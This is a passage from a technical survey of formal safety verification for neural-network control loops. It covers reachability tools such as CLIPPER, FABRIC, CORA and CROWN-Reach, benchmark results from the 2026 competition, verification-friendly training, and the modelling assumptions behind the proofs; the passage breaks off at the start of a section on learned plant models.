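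CLIPPER, which Akinwande and colleagues introduced in September 2026, can make such cuts. It works on the graph of the unrolled loop and gives linear bounds not only to the controller's neurons but also to the plant's nonlinear functions. For each function f it starts from a grid of points with a lower value L(p) and an upper value U(p) at each point p, chosen so that joining the values encloses f. It then picks a slope a and shifts the line until it clears every grid point. The lower line is a·x + b with

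b = min over all grid points p of (L(p) − a·p),

and the upper line uses the maximum of U(p) − a·p, with a slope of its own. Any slope gives a sound bound, so the tool can optimise it.

For example, take f(x) = x² with grid points −1, 0 and 1. The upper values can be 1, 0 and 1, and the lower values 0.75, −0.25 and 0.75. With slope 0, the result is −0.25 ≤ x² ≤ 1, a gap of 1.25. After a split at the grid point 0, slope 1 on the right half gives

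x − 0.25 ≤ x² ≤ x,

a gap of only 0.25. The left half is the mirror image.

CLIPPER then applies branch and bound to the entire graph, with two kinds of split:

- A neuron split divides the input range of one neuron at one time step. For a ReLU, a split at zero fixes whether the neuron is active.
- A state split divides the range of one state variable at one time step. At step 0 this is an ordinary cut of the initial set. At a later step it narrows the input range of that step's controller copy and of every plant function that uses the variable.

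If a state split does not fall on a grid point, CLIPPER extends each part outwards to the nearest grid point. The parts then overlap, which is sound but means the tool covers some states twice.

To choose a split, CLIPPER works backwards through the graph and computes the gradient of the final bound with respect to each node, which indicates how sensitive the bound is to changes there. It splits the node with the largest gradient, at or near the middle of that node's range. Using the gradient for both neuron splits and state splits lets CLIPPER compare them directly. The gradient only estimates how much a split would help, and Akinwande and colleagues leave better rules to future work.

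CLIPPER first encloses the reachable states at each step in a box. If a box extends outside the safe region, CLIPPER goes back and carries linear bounds across several steps. If it splits a box at an intermediate step, it has to recompute the later boxes for each part, because the tighter plant bounds hold only for trajectories that pass through that part.

Akinwande and colleagues measured the effect of intermediate splits by comparing the full set of state splits with splits of the initial set alone. Both versions stopped at 96 pieces.

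| Benchmark | Splits allowed | Time (s) | Volume of the final set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | any step | 107.9 | 5.40 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Unicycle | initial set only | 86.1 | 7.39 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Attitude control | any step | 2,619 | 2.71 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Attitude control | initial set only | 2,272 | 4.53 × 10⁻⁷ |

Intermediate splits made the final sets 1.4 and 1.7 times smaller by volume, but the computation took 25% and 15% longer. Because volume is the product of the widths in all four or six variables, the sets are only about 8% narrower per variable on average. The comparison does not show which version is better for a given computing time, since the simpler version could have used the extra time for more pieces.

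A second comparison tested the plant bounds without any splitting. The unicycle's plant contains products such as x₄cos(x₃), which CLIPPER bounds as a single function of two variables. Breaking each product into simpler operations and bounding those separately gave a set with 3.3 times less volume at step 15, but took seven times as long. CLIPPER therefore starts with looser bounds that are faster to compute and uses the time saved to refine them.

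On these benchmarks, CLIPPER never used a neuron split. The unicycle's controller has 500 neurons, but only seven could change between active and inactive in the first pass, and most of the error came from the plant. The results therefore support using state splits but show little about combining them with neuron splits.

A camera-based emergency brake is a harder test. The state consists of the car's speed and its distance to an obstacle, and an earlier study had divided the state space into a grid of 10,000 cells. Simulation had shown some cells to be unsafe and set-based analysis had proved others safe, but 3,868 remained inconclusive. Akinwande and colleagues settled 1,116 of these, leaving 2,752 open. Some cells needed no analysis of the network. The controller cannot command negative braking, and drag slows the car even without braking, so a cell is safe if drag alone would stop the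 car in time. Akinwande and colleagues expect the open cells to need neuron splits, which CLIPPER's rule did not select here either.

### Computing backward sets

The analysis can also work backward from the unsafe set. In the scalar loop with d = 0.1, only states with |x| > 2.2 can enter the unsafe set in one step. These states are all outside the safe region, so a single backward step proves safety for every horizon.

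This calculation inverts the closed loop by hand. As Rober and colleagues explain, a trained network usually has no inverse. A ReLU outputs 0 for every negative input, so the input can't be recovered from that output, and a weight matrix can also map different vectors to the same result. Bak and Tran avoided the problem in their ACAS Xu search by rounding the network's inputs, which changed the system.

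Rober and colleagues keep the original network and use only forward bounds. Suppose the scalar plant has no disturbance, its actuator can deliver any u from −3 to 3, and the target is the interval [1.2, 2]. Their method takes three steps:

1. Ignore the network and find every state from which some permitted u leads to the target. From 1.2x + u in [1.2, 2] it follows that x lies in [−1.5, 4.17].
2. Bound the network on this interval. Parallel lines give −0.7x − 0.77 ≤ u ≤ −0.7x + 0.77.
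3. Find the smallest and largest x for which some u between these bounds leads to the target. The result is [0.86, 4.17].

The exact answer is [2.4, 4], since the loop halves the state. The computed interval, [0.86, 4.17], overlaps the initial set [−1, 1], so the check is inconclusive. Repeating steps 2 and 3 on the computed interval gives the exact answer, because x is always positive there and both neurons are linear. This repetition is called domain refinement. With several state variables, step 3 solves two linear programmes per variable.

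The set computed for an obstacle must contain every state that could lead to the obstacle, so it has to be an over-approximation. If the initial set does not intersect this set, the loop avoids the obstacle. A goal requires an under-approximation, because every state in the computed set must be certain to lead to the goal. The loop reaches the goal if the initial set lies inside this under-approximation.

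Disturbances widen the gap between the states that may reach the target and those that must reach it whatever the disturbance. With |w| ≤ 0.1 and the same target, the states that may reach it in one step form the interval [2.2, 4.2], and those that must form the interval [2.6, 3.8].

Working backwards helps most when trajectories can pass an obstacle on either side. Rober and colleagues trained a small network to steer a ground robot around a square obstacle, and started the robot on the line where the network switches between steering left and right. The forward method enclosed both groups of trajectories in one convex set that covered the obstacle, so it could not prove safety. Splitting the initial set would help only if the split followed that line, which may be difficult. The backward sets did not touch the initial set, which proved safety for nine steps. Computing them took 2.35 seconds,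 compared with 0.5 for the forward method. When the team retrained the network to drive some states into the obstacle, the fifth and sixth backward sets touched the initial set, and the method correctly did not certify the loop.

Backward reachable sets also accumulate wrapping error. A second pass can reduce this error by requiring each trajectory to satisfy the network bounds at every step on its way to the target. For a mass moving along a line, the second pass reduced the excess area of the last set from 22 times the true area to 2.7 times, while computing time rose from 1.3 to 3.4 seconds.

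Splitting either the set from step 1 or the target set can reduce the remaining excess. Splitting the set from step 1 tightens the network bounds only for the current step. The next step back must use bounds that hold on the whole previous backward set, so some error remains however finely the set is split. Splitting the target set makes the backward set for each part smaller at every step. Rober, Everett and colleagues (2022), in *A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops*, combine the two and report almost ten times less error than either gives alone in the same computing time.

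The amount of computation again grows quickly with the number of variables. The robot has two variables, and dividing the range of each into four parts requires 576 linear programmes over nine steps. The same division with twelve variables would require about 3.6 billion.

### FABRIC

FABRIC, which Akinwande and colleagues published in March 2026, joins forward and backward analysis for nonlinear plants. It divides a horizon of T steps into F forward steps from the initial set and B backward steps from the target. The two parts meet at step F:

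- To prove that the loop avoids an unsafe set, the forward enclosures up to step F must not touch the unsafe set, and the one at step F must not touch any of the over-approximated backward sets.
- To prove that the loop reaches a goal, the forward enclosure at step F must lie inside an under-approximated set of states that must reach the goal in B steps.

In both cases, the last B forward steps, where accumulated error is usually largest, are unnecessary. Backward steps take more computation than forward ones, so Akinwande and colleagues use at least three forward steps for every backward step. For the unicycle, they use 47 forward steps and 3 backward steps.

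The over-approximation method extends domain refinement to nonlinear plants and encodes the plant bounds and the ReLU network as a mixed-integer programme. Over five backward steps, its sets were about 3.5 times smaller than an earlier tool's for the TORA cart, 40 times smaller for the unicycle and 2,900 times smaller for attitude control, partly because the earlier tool often ran into the time limit.

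The under-approximations need no inverse either. One variant samples states from the over-approximation and keeps those whose forward enclosures lie in the goal. It then fits the largest box inside the convex hull of the kept samples. Checking the samples does not verify the states between them, so the method computes a forward enclosure of the entire box and accepts it only if this enclosure lies in the goal. An earlier tool found sets nearly twice as large for the TORA cart, but it did not certify them, and it found no usable set for the other two plants.

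The table shows the times in seconds for the medium-sized controllers. The forward-only method checks both properties in one run, while FABRIC needs a separate run for each.

| Benchmark | Forward only, both properties | FABRIC, reach | FABRIC, avoid | FABRIC, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 2.2 | 10.1 | 6.6 | 16.7 |
| Unicycle | 1,158 | 261 | 260 | 521 |
| Attitude control | 5,823 | 7,350 | 3,459 | 10,808 |

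For the unicycle, FABRIC was 4.4 to 7.6 times faster across all controller sizes when checking either the reach or the avoid property alone, and 2.2 to 3.7 times faster when checking both. For the TORA cart, the backward steps took more time than they saved. For attitude control, FABRIC was about 1.7 times faster on the avoid property but slower on the reach property, where it has to certify candidate boxes repeatedly.

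These gains are relative to the same group's earlier mixed-integer method. Six months later, CLIPPER was faster than that method on every benchmark both support. The gains show that backward steps can save time when forward analysis is slow, but not that FABRIC is faster than the best forward tools. FABRIC's user also has to choose F and B in advance, a choice Akinwande and colleagues have not yet automated.

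## What current tools have proved

Sasaki and colleagues report on the broadest test of these methods, a yearly friendly competition. In its 2026 edition, published in July, the developers of CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach applied their tools to twelve benchmarks. Every tool ran on the same server, with a 64-core processor and 995 GB of memory. The organisers say they want to present the range of existing solutions, not to rank them.

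Even on the same hardware, the tools' running times depend on more than their algorithms, because the tools use different programming languages and their developers choose settings for each benchmark in advance. For the TORA cart with the ReLU controller, JuliaReach's developers divided the initial set into 240 boxes and analysed them one after another, while CROWN-Reach's developers used 12 boxes. The published times do not include the time spent finding these settings.

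### Sizes of the benchmarks

The following are the sizes of all the problems except the collision-avoidance benchmark VerticalCAS. A controller of size 3 × 64 has three hidden layers of 64 neurons each. The widths are in each benchmark's own units. Some of the network sizes come from Akinwande and colleagues, who reused nine of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | State variables | Controller | Control periods | Width of the initial set |
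|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 50 | positions 20 and 1, speeds 0.2 |
| TORA, ReLU controller | 4 | 3 × 100 | 20 | 0.1 |
| TORA, sigmoid and tanh controllers | 4 | 3 × 20 | 10 | 0.02 to 0.03 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 | 50 | positions 0.05, heading and speed 0.01 |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 2 × 25 | 20 | 0.175 and 0.2 |
| Double pendulum | 4 | at most 1,000 neurons | 20 | 0.3 |
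| Airplane | 12 | 100, 100 and 20 | 20 | 1 in six variables, 0 in the rest |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 | 30 | 0.01 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 50 | 0.8 in six variables, 0 in the rest |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 | positions 36, speeds 0.56 |
| Navigation | 4 | 2 × 64 | 30 | positions 0.2, heading and speed 0 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | at most 1,000 neurons | 500 | 0.2 and 0.1 |

No controller has more than a thousand neurons or more than five hidden layers. Sasaki and colleagues call these architectures fairly simple and note that tools can analyse larger networks in isolation. All the specifications cover a finite time, from 0.4 seconds for one double pendulum to 40 seconds for the spacecraft.

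### Verdicts in the 2026 competition

The table lists verdicts and times in seconds. A dash means the developers reported no result, and "smaller set" means the proof holds only for a reduced initial set.

| Instance | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | proved, 3.2 | proved, 2.9 | proved, 0.5 | proved, 0.12 |
| TORA, ReLU | proved, 9.0 | proved, 2.9 | proved, 65.6 | – |
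| TORA, sigmoid | proved, 4.7 | proved, 7.1 | proved, 0.15 | proved, 0.04 |
| TORA, tanh | proved, 2.4 | proved, 5.9 | proved, 0.12 | proved, 0.04 |
| Unicycle | proved, 8.0 | proved, 10.5 | proved, 7.1 | – |
| Single pendulum | proved, 4.1 | proved, 0.6 | proved, 4.1 | violated, 0.03 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" | inconclusive, 5.6 | proved, 67.3 | proved, 824.7 | – |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" | violated, 5.6 | violated, 1.2 | violated, 0.4 | – |
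| Airplane | violated, 6.8 | violated, 6.1 | violated, 1.9 | – |
| Attitude control | proved, 5.2 | proved, 3.2 | proved, 7.2 | unclear, 0.9 |
| Quadrotor | proved, 33.4 | proved, 3,466 | smaller set, 9.5 | – |
| Spacecraft docking | inconclusive, 95.0 | – | smaller set, 7.5 | – |
| Navigation, ordinary training | proved, 411.6 | proved, 134.9 | inconclusive | – |
| Navigation, set-based training | proved, 2.3 | proved, 22.5 | proved, 7.6 | proved, 32.6 |
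| Cart-pole | smaller set, 227.2 | inconclusive, 6.5 | – | – |

At least one tool proved 11 of these 15 instances, and three tools found violations in two more. Spacecraft docking and the cart-pole remain open for their full initial sets.

immrax's verdicts concern slightly different systems, because it lets the controller act continuously. On attitude control, the competition report contradicts itself: its table marks immrax's result as a violation, while its text says that immrax verified the benchmark.

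The quadrotor is the largest system with a proof. Its controller must bring the altitude into the range from 0.94 to 1.06 within five seconds and keep it there. CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach divided the initial set into 1,024 boxes and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach succeeded only when its developers shrank the initial range of each varying quantity from ±0.4 to ±0.004, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume. The specification covers only altitude, so the proof does not bound how far the quadrotor drifts sideways.

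No tool has proved spacecraft docking safe, though the problem has only four state variables and a linear plant. The spacecraft's speed must never exceed 0.2 + 0.002054·d, where d is its distance from the target. At the corner of the initial set nearest the target, d is about 99 and the limit is about 0.403. The highest initial speed allowed is 0.396, within 2% of that limit, so even a slight overestimate of the reachable set can make the check fail.

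JuliaReach's proof covers initial speeds half as large, up to 0.198, which is allowed at any distance. The nonlinear specification, which Sasaki and colleagues blame for the benchmark's difficulty, cannot be the whole explanation. CORA's enclosure grew enormously over time while the simulated trajectories looked stable, and that growth would also prevent a proof of a simpler speed limit.

For the cart-pole, a likely obstacle is the number of control periods. The controller updates every 0.02 seconds, so a ten-second simulation runs the network 500 times, ten times as often as any other benchmark in the table. The organisers suggest that these frequent updates make the enclosures looser. The target is also narrow, because the cart's position, the pole's angle and its angular velocity must all stay within 0.001 of zero between eight and ten seconds. CORA's proof took 227 seconds and covers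 an initial set with every radius cut to 40%, which in four dimensions leaves 2.6% of the original volume.

A single trajectory was enough to prove each of the two violations, so they provide little evidence about the limits of the tools. The airplane leaves the permitted range of sideways positions within seven control periods if every varying quantity starts at its highest value. For the double pendulum, the "more robust" controller fails and the "less robust" one passes, but their specifications differ. All four variables start between 1 and 1.3, and the upper limit is 1.5 for the "more robust" controller and 2 for the other.

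*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covers the previous edition, which had the same benchmarks and hardware and a fifth tool, NNV. The verdicts hardly changed for the four tools that returned, and the clearest progress was in speed. JuliaReach's time fell from 40 minutes to 14 on the "less robust" double pendulum and from 232 seconds to 66 on the TORA cart with the ReLU controller. Its developers had rewritten its Taylor-model libraries, partly because updates to the Julia compiler had slowed the old code.

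### A comparison in discrete time

In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues compared CLIPPER, their branch-and-bound tool, with five others. They used twelve instances from nine of the competition's benchmarks, leaving out VerticalCAS, the double pendulum and the cart-pole. They converted each plant to a discrete-time system with the forward Euler rule, so a proof covers only the approximate plant at the end of each time step.

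Eight of the twelve specifications hold in this version. The table gives the time in seconds that each tool needed to prove each one. OvertPoly and OVERTVerify use mixed-integer programmes.

| Instance | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | CROWN-Reach | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | inconclusive | 12.0 | 111 |
| TORA, ReLU | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 | inconclusive | 562 | 984 |
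| Unicycle | 79.1 | 13.3 | inconclusive | inconclusive | 3,941 | 16,348 |
| Attitude control | 3.5 | inconclusive | 20.0 | 2.4 | unsupported | unsupported |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 865.1 | 265.1 | inconclusive | inconclusive | unsupported | unsupported |
| Navigation, set-based training | 105.5 | 7.4 | inconclusive | inconclusive | unsupported | unsupported |
| Quadrotor | inconclusive | inconclusive | inconclusive | inconclusive | unsupported | unsupported |
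| Spacecraft docking | inconclusive | inconclusive | inconclusive | inconclusive | unsupported | unsupported |

Four of the paper's twelve instances have false specifications. Of the other eight, CLIPPER certified six and CORA five. The paper's headline totals are ten instances solved for CLIPPER, eight for CORA and seven for immrax, but these count a false specification as solved if the tool finishes computing its reachable sets. That measures speed and scale but does not prove safety. No tool solved the quadrotor or the docking problem.

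CORA's reachable sets had the smallest final volume on six instances, CLIPPER's on two, and immrax's and CROWN-Reach's on one each. Akinwande and colleagues attribute CORA's advantage on the unicycle and navigation problems to the shapes it uses to represent sets. CLIPPER reports each reachable set as a box, which fits loosely when a vehicle turns. It compensates by splitting more often, which takes longer.

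The results from the competition and from this comparison cannot be combined into one ranking, because the Euler rule used here changes the systems' motion. It makes three specifications false that several tools had proved in continuous time. On the same eight instances, CORA and CROWN-Reach each proved seven in the competition, but here CORA proved five and CROWN-Reach proved one.

The tools also ran under different conditions. CROWN-Reach has no discrete-time mode, so Akinwande and colleagues changed its source code but kept its developers' settings for continuous time, which may suit the discrete problem poorly. JuliaReach ran only in the competition, and CLIPPER only in the discrete-time comparison. The hardware was a desktop computer with a 16-core processor and a graphics card.

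CLIPPER's developers ran every tool themselves, so they may have tuned some better than others. To check for this, they compared their settings with those in each tool's competition scripts, then reran CORA with settings specific to each benchmark. One difference remained on cruise control, where they limited the detail of CORA's sets because its usual setting made it crash.

### Training controllers that are easier to verify

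Two networks can steer a plant identically and still differ in how easy they are to verify. In the scalar loop, the controller ReLU(−0.7x) − ReLU(0.7x) equals −0.7x, but both neurons bend at zero. The controller

u = 2 − ReLU(0.7x + 2)

also equals −0.7x throughout the safe region [−1.2, 1.2], and its only neuron is always active there. Linear bounds are therefore exact. With disturbances up to 0.5, the parallel bounds on the original network were inconclusive, but the new network gives a first-step radius of 1 and a proof for all time. An ordinary reward cannot distinguish between these two networks because their trajectories are the same, but a training objective that includes the computed bounds can.

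The competition's navigation benchmark tests this idea. A robot has to pass an obstacle and be in a goal region after six seconds. The developers trained one controller by ordinary reinforcement learning and another by using a whole set of possible states, instead of single points, in each update. Both controllers have two hidden layers of 64 neurons.

| Tool and setting | Ordinary training (s) | Set-based training (s) |
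|---|---|---|
| CORA, competition | 411.6 | 2.3 |
| CROWN-Reach, competition | 134.9 | 22.5 |
| JuliaReach, competition | inconclusive | 7.6 |
| CORA, discrete time | 265.1 | 7.4 |
| CLIPPER, discrete time | 865.1 | 105.5 |

Set-based training made CORA's proof about 180 times faster in the competition and 36 times faster in discrete time. It made CROWN-Reach's proof about six times faster and CLIPPER's about eight times faster. CORA had to split the initial set recursively for the ordinary controller, and CROWN-Reach needed 640 boxes for that controller but 25 for the set-trained one. All three tools were faster on the set-trained controller, but the figures come from a single pair of networks. Both controllers satisfy the specification, and Sasaki and colleagues do not compare the controllers' speed, energy use or smoothness.

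*Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* puts reachability directly into the training objective. At every training iteration, CROWN computes a box around the reachable set at each step. The objective then combines several quantities:

- the distance from the centre of each box to the goal;
- the overlap of the boxes with the goal and the obstacles;
- the total volume of the boxes;
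- the change from one box to the next late in the run, which encourages an invariant set.

All of these depend smoothly enough on the network's weights for gradient-based training. There is no separate reward from the environment.

To isolate the effect of the volume term, one experiment compared two controllers for a vehicle with three state variables, one trained with a weight of 4 on this term and the other with a weight of 0.05. The larger weight gave much tighter computed boxes, although sampled trajectories of the two systems looked almost identical. In another run, the box at step 23 lay inside the box at step 22, which makes the step 22 box invariant. That box is about 5.5 long and 1 wide in position, so the vehicle might stay in it without settling in the 1-by-1 goal region.

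The same method trained a controller for a simplified quadrotor with six state variables. Each variable's initial range was 1 wide, and the computed boxes avoided both obstacles for 20 steps. The obstacle terms are penalties, so training can produce a controller that violates the specification, and the finished network still needs a separate check.

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* trains both controllers and plant models in a similar way. It adds a penalty to the usual error in tracking or prediction:

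total loss = usual error + λ · average of log(1 + V),

where V is the sum of the box widths over all variables and steps, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The logarithm keeps very large sets from dominating the updates. Training starts with one-step predictions and gradually lengthens the horizon, because early networks produce sets that grow too quickly for stable learning.

The researchers tested the result on a quadrotor and on a robot that pushes a T-shaped block, using 1,000 random initial sets. The computed sets became substantially tighter, but task performance fell slightly. Such a loss is plausible in general, because reducing two quantities at once may lead to a larger tracking error alongside smaller sets. The vehicle with three state variables showed no visible loss, but two weights on one task are too few to show when a stronger penalty would start to reduce performance.

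Set-based training has also been applied to networks that turn camera images into robot actions. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) compares the width of the enclosure of a network's actions with the largest change that an attack could produce within the same input set. The median ratio was about 16 with set-based training and more than 500 for each of three other training methods. The study also tests whether the robot still behaves acceptably on ten tasks, because a network that ignored its input would have very tight bounds but be useless. The bounds cover the network's actions but not where the robot ends up, so a closed-loop proof would still need a model of the robot and the camera.

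### What stops each method

CORA verified a system with twelve state variables but failed on one with four, so the number of variables alone does not predict which problems the tools can solve. The width of the initial set, the number of control periods and the margin to the unsafe set also matter.

CORA's main difficulty on the open problems is the growth of its enclosures. Akinwande and colleagues attribute its failures on the discrete-time airplane and attitude problems to the computation its sets require, which increases with the size of the state and the network. The competition results do not fit this explanation well, because CORA proved the attitude problem in 5 seconds and the larger quadrotor problem in 33. The discrete-time version or CORA's settings may have contributed to the failures.

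CROWN-Reach depends heavily on splitting. If the quadrotor's initial ranges were twice as wide, the proof would need 65,536 boxes of the same size instead of 1,024, and at the same rate it would take about 62 hours. JuliaReach is not precise enough for the quadrotor's wide initial set, although its developers report that simulations suggest the controller is correct. immrax already needed 225 boxes for the navigation problem, and its developers reported no results on the systems with twelve variables.

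The mixed-integer tools require ReLU controllers, which rules out seven of the eight instances they do not support. The eighth, the airplane, has a ReLU controller, but its twelve state variables and six control inputs make the mixed-integer programme too large. OVERTVerify took four and a half hours even on the unicycle, which has four state variables.

Longer horizons remain a problem for DiffReach, the tool behind the penalty on box widths, but splitting the ranges of the quadrotor's three orientation angles helps. At five times the original horizon, splitting reduced the share of tubes that grew without bound from 42% to 24%. Among the tubes that stayed bounded, the median ratio of tube volume to sampled-set volume fell from 18.6 to 6.2.

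The competition's controllers are small, so they are weak evidence of how large a network the tools could handle in a loop. The camera-based emergency brake, which uses a convolutional network, is a harder test. Akinwande and colleagues analysed it for 120 hours on a data-centre graphics processor. Although its state has only two variables, the results were inconclusive for most of the cells they started from.

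## What a proof assumes about the real system

A safety proof covers the plant equation, the network and the sets of states and disturbances that the analyst supplied. Everett observes that the models engineers use to design a controller usually differ from the system they deploy. The proof holds for the deployed system only if the model allows for all of these differences. Analysts usually allow for them by enlarging the disturbance set, which requires a bound on each source of error.

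### Time steps and control timing

Tools in the competition proved three specifications that are false in the discrete-time comparison by Akinwande and colleagues. Two of them require the TORA cart to reach its goal, one under the sigmoid controller and the other under the tanh controller. The third requires the single pendulum to enter its safe range in time and stay there. The initial sets, goal and safe sets, control periods and horizons match those that Sasaki and colleagues give for the competition. The comparison differs in its plant, which moves by one forward Euler step per control period.

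For the cart, this change puts the goal out of reach. The position x₁ starts near −0.76 and the speed x₂ near −0.44. Within 5 seconds, x₁ must lie between −0.1 and 0.2 while x₂ lies between −0.9 and −0.6. The spring alone moves the point (x₁, x₂) around a circle and would bring it to about (0.21, −0.85) after 5 seconds. That is just outside the goal, so a small push from the arm is enough. With Euler steps of 0.5 seconds, the motion becomes

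x₁(k+1) = x₁(k) + 0.5x₂(k), x₂(k+1) = x₂(k) − 0.5x₁(k) + 0.05 sin(x₃(k)).

Each step multiplies the distance from the origin by √1.25, or about 1.118, and the arm can reduce the result by at most 0.05. The distance is at least 0.864 at the start, 0.916 after one step and 0.974 after two, and it keeps growing. Every point of the goal lies within 0.922 of the origin, so the cart cannot be in the goal from step two onwards. It is also outside the goal at steps zero and one, because x₁ is below −0.7. No controller, however well trained, could meet the specification in this model.

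Shorter integration steps reduce the error, and they can be used while the network still runs once every 0.5 seconds. Without the arm, steps of 0.5 seconds triple the distance from the origin over 5 seconds. Steps of 0.1 seconds increase it by 28%, and steps of 0.01 seconds by 2.5%.

The pendulum starts at an angle between 1 and 1.175 radians and must be between 0 and 1 from half a second onwards. The Euler rule updates the angle using the velocity at the start of each 0.05-second step, so it omits the 0.00125a that an acceleration a adds to the angle during the step. Over ten steps, the omitted terms add up to 0.025 times the change in angular velocity. If the velocity goes from 0.2 to −0.6, the computed angle is about 0.02 radians too high when the limit takes effect. This is only an estimate, because the network also reacts to the wrong angle, but it shows how a specification with little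 margin can fail.

The pendulum also fails when the controller acts continuously. immrax analyses this version, and its simulation from the upper corner of the initial set does not fall below 1 radian within half a second. A likely reason is that a continuous controller reduces its push as soon as the pendulum starts to respond, while a sampled controller holds its strong first push for the whole control period.

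| Model of time | TORA cart, sigmoid and tanh controllers | Single pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| continuous plant, sampled controller | holds | holds |
| continuous plant, continuous feedback | holds | fails |
| one Euler step per control period | fails | fails |

The plant x′ = x + u with u = −2x, from the first section, showed the opposite effect. It was stable under continuous feedback but could become unstable under sampling. An analyst therefore cannot assume that either timing model is the cautious choice.

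The Euler rule can also miss a violation. For example, suppose the plant is x′ = x, starting in [−1, 1], with the safe region |x| ≤ 2.5 and a horizon of one second. Two Euler steps of half a second give a radius of 1.5² = 2.25, which is within the safe region, but the true radius is e, about 2.72, which is outside it.

The remedy is to bound the rule's error. By Taylor's theorem, the error of one step of length h is at most h²/2 times the largest value of |x″| during the step. In this example x″ = x, and the state less than doubles in half a second, so the error is at most 0.25r for a set of radius r. Adding this bound makes the radius grow by a factor of 1.75 per step, to 3.06 after two steps. The result is then inconclusive rather than a false proof of safety. Tools that use Taylor models for a continuous plant already include such an error term.

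Real controllers also need time to compute. If the scalar controller's output reaches the actuator one step late, and the actuator does nothing until then, the largest disturbance takes the state from x = 1 to 1.2 + 0.1 = 1.3, outside the safe region. An analyst can model a known delay exactly by storing the pending control input as an extra state variable. If the delay is uncertain, the proof must cover every delay in its range.

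### Sensor and estimation error

In the scalar loop, a sensor error of at most e adds up to 0.7e to each step, so the long-run radius rises from 0.2 to 0.2 + 1.4e. Once e exceeds 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, this radius is larger than 1.2 and the loop is no longer safe for all time. The controller with weights −1.7 and 1.7 has the same long-run radius of 0.2 when its sensor is perfect, but it tolerates errors only up to 0.5/1.7, or about 0.29.

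Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, treat the estimation error as an adversary in a differential equation over the state space. They first choose a function l(x) that is zero or negative exactly on the unsafe set. The value V(x, t) is the smallest l that the worst disturbance d and the worst error e can bring about between time t and the horizon T. For a controller π that receives the estimate x + e, this value satisfies

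min{ ∂V/∂t + H, l − V } = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x),

where H is the smallest value of ∇V · f(x, π(x + e), d) over all permitted d and e. The gradient ∇V points in the direction in which V rises fastest, so H describes the combination that lowers V fastest. A solver works backwards from T on a grid of states. Every initial state with a positive value is safe, whatever the errors do within their bounds.

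For a simple control law, the method can compute H exactly. For a network, it uses α,β-CROWN to bound the outputs over all estimates that may occur at a given state, then lets the plant receive any input within those bounds. Computing a separate range for each grid state preserves how the controller reacts to the state, which a single output range for the whole set would lose. On a simplified task in which a rover avoids one obstacle, the tool NNV computed sets with 1.9 to 3.2 times the volume of those from this method.

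The disadvantage is the size of the grid. For a rover with three state variables, a grid with 100 points per variable and 100 points in time has 100 million points, and bounding the network at all of them took about 30 minutes on a graphics processor. The same resolution for twelve state variables would need 10²⁴ points before adding time. A grid also gives only an approximate solution of the equation, so a strict proof would need a bound on the approximation error too.

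Lin and colleagues apply the method to an aircraft that taxis at 5 metres per second and must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline. A network estimates its sideways position and heading from camera images, and a simple formula converts these estimates into a turning rate. To bound the network's errors, they ran it on test images from a flight simulator and chose limits that cover a given share of the observed errors. With limits covering a share of up to 0.9968, they could prove the initial state safe over 20 seconds. At 0.997, the original controller was no longer safe, but other choices of its two gains were.

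The proof covers runs in which the error is as large as the limits allow at every moment, but not runs in which an error exceeds them. If each image independently had a 0.32% chance of producing an error beyond the limits, a camera taking ten images a second would produce at least one such image in about 47% of 20-second runs. A single bad estimate would rarely steer the aircraft off the runway, but successive images resemble each other, so a shadow that causes one bad estimate may keep causing them for several seconds.

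Random sampling of the errors does not reliably find the worst case. For the rover's conventional controller, Lin and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs from every grid state with uniformly drawn estimation errors. The results settled after the first 1,000 runs from each state but still missed many unsafe states, probably because independent errors partly cancel. In the scalar loop, independent uniform errors between −e and e make the state fluctuate with a standard deviation of about 0.47e, whereas an error that always pushes the same way moves it by 1.4e. More runs of the same kind would mostly produce similarly small deviations.

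In the rover example, the assumed position error grows in the dark by 0.1 metres per second in each direction, and the heading error by 0.02 radians per second, until the rover switches on its headlights. The method uses these growing error bounds to compute how long the rover can safely drive without light from each state, so the rover uses its headlights only when they are needed to keep the safety guarantee.

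### Controllers that see images

Bounding the estimation error works when the camera and its network estimate a few numbers, such as position and heading. A network that turns an image directly into a control input produces no such estimates, so researchers verify it together with a model of the images.

Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on an emergency brake of this kind. An earlier paper, *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, replaced the camera with the generator of a generative adversarial network, which is trained to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. The generator receives the distance to the obstacle and four latent variables, each between −0.01 and 0.01, with new values at every control step. The generator and controller together form a single network that maps distance, speed and latent variables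 to braking force. The earlier analysis could link at most three control steps before the joined network became too large. CLIPPER carries the bounds across more steps, with a separate set of latent variables for each, but it still left most of the difficult cells unresolved.

Even a complete proof would cover only the images that this generator can produce within those limits. It would cover rain or a dirty lens only if the generator had learned to draw them. The proof holds for the real car if, at every distance and speed, the braking force computed from the real image lies in the range that the verifier allowed for that state. Engineers can test this condition on recorded drives with known distances. A single force outside the range would disprove it, but passing the test is evidence only for the conditions of those drives. Everett listed realistic camera and lidar perception as an open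 problem in 2021, and the braking example suggests that it still is.

### Learned plant models

Suppose a learned model M replaces the true plant f and the two never differ by more than δ:

|f(x, u) − M(x, u)| ≤ δ for every x and u in a region D.

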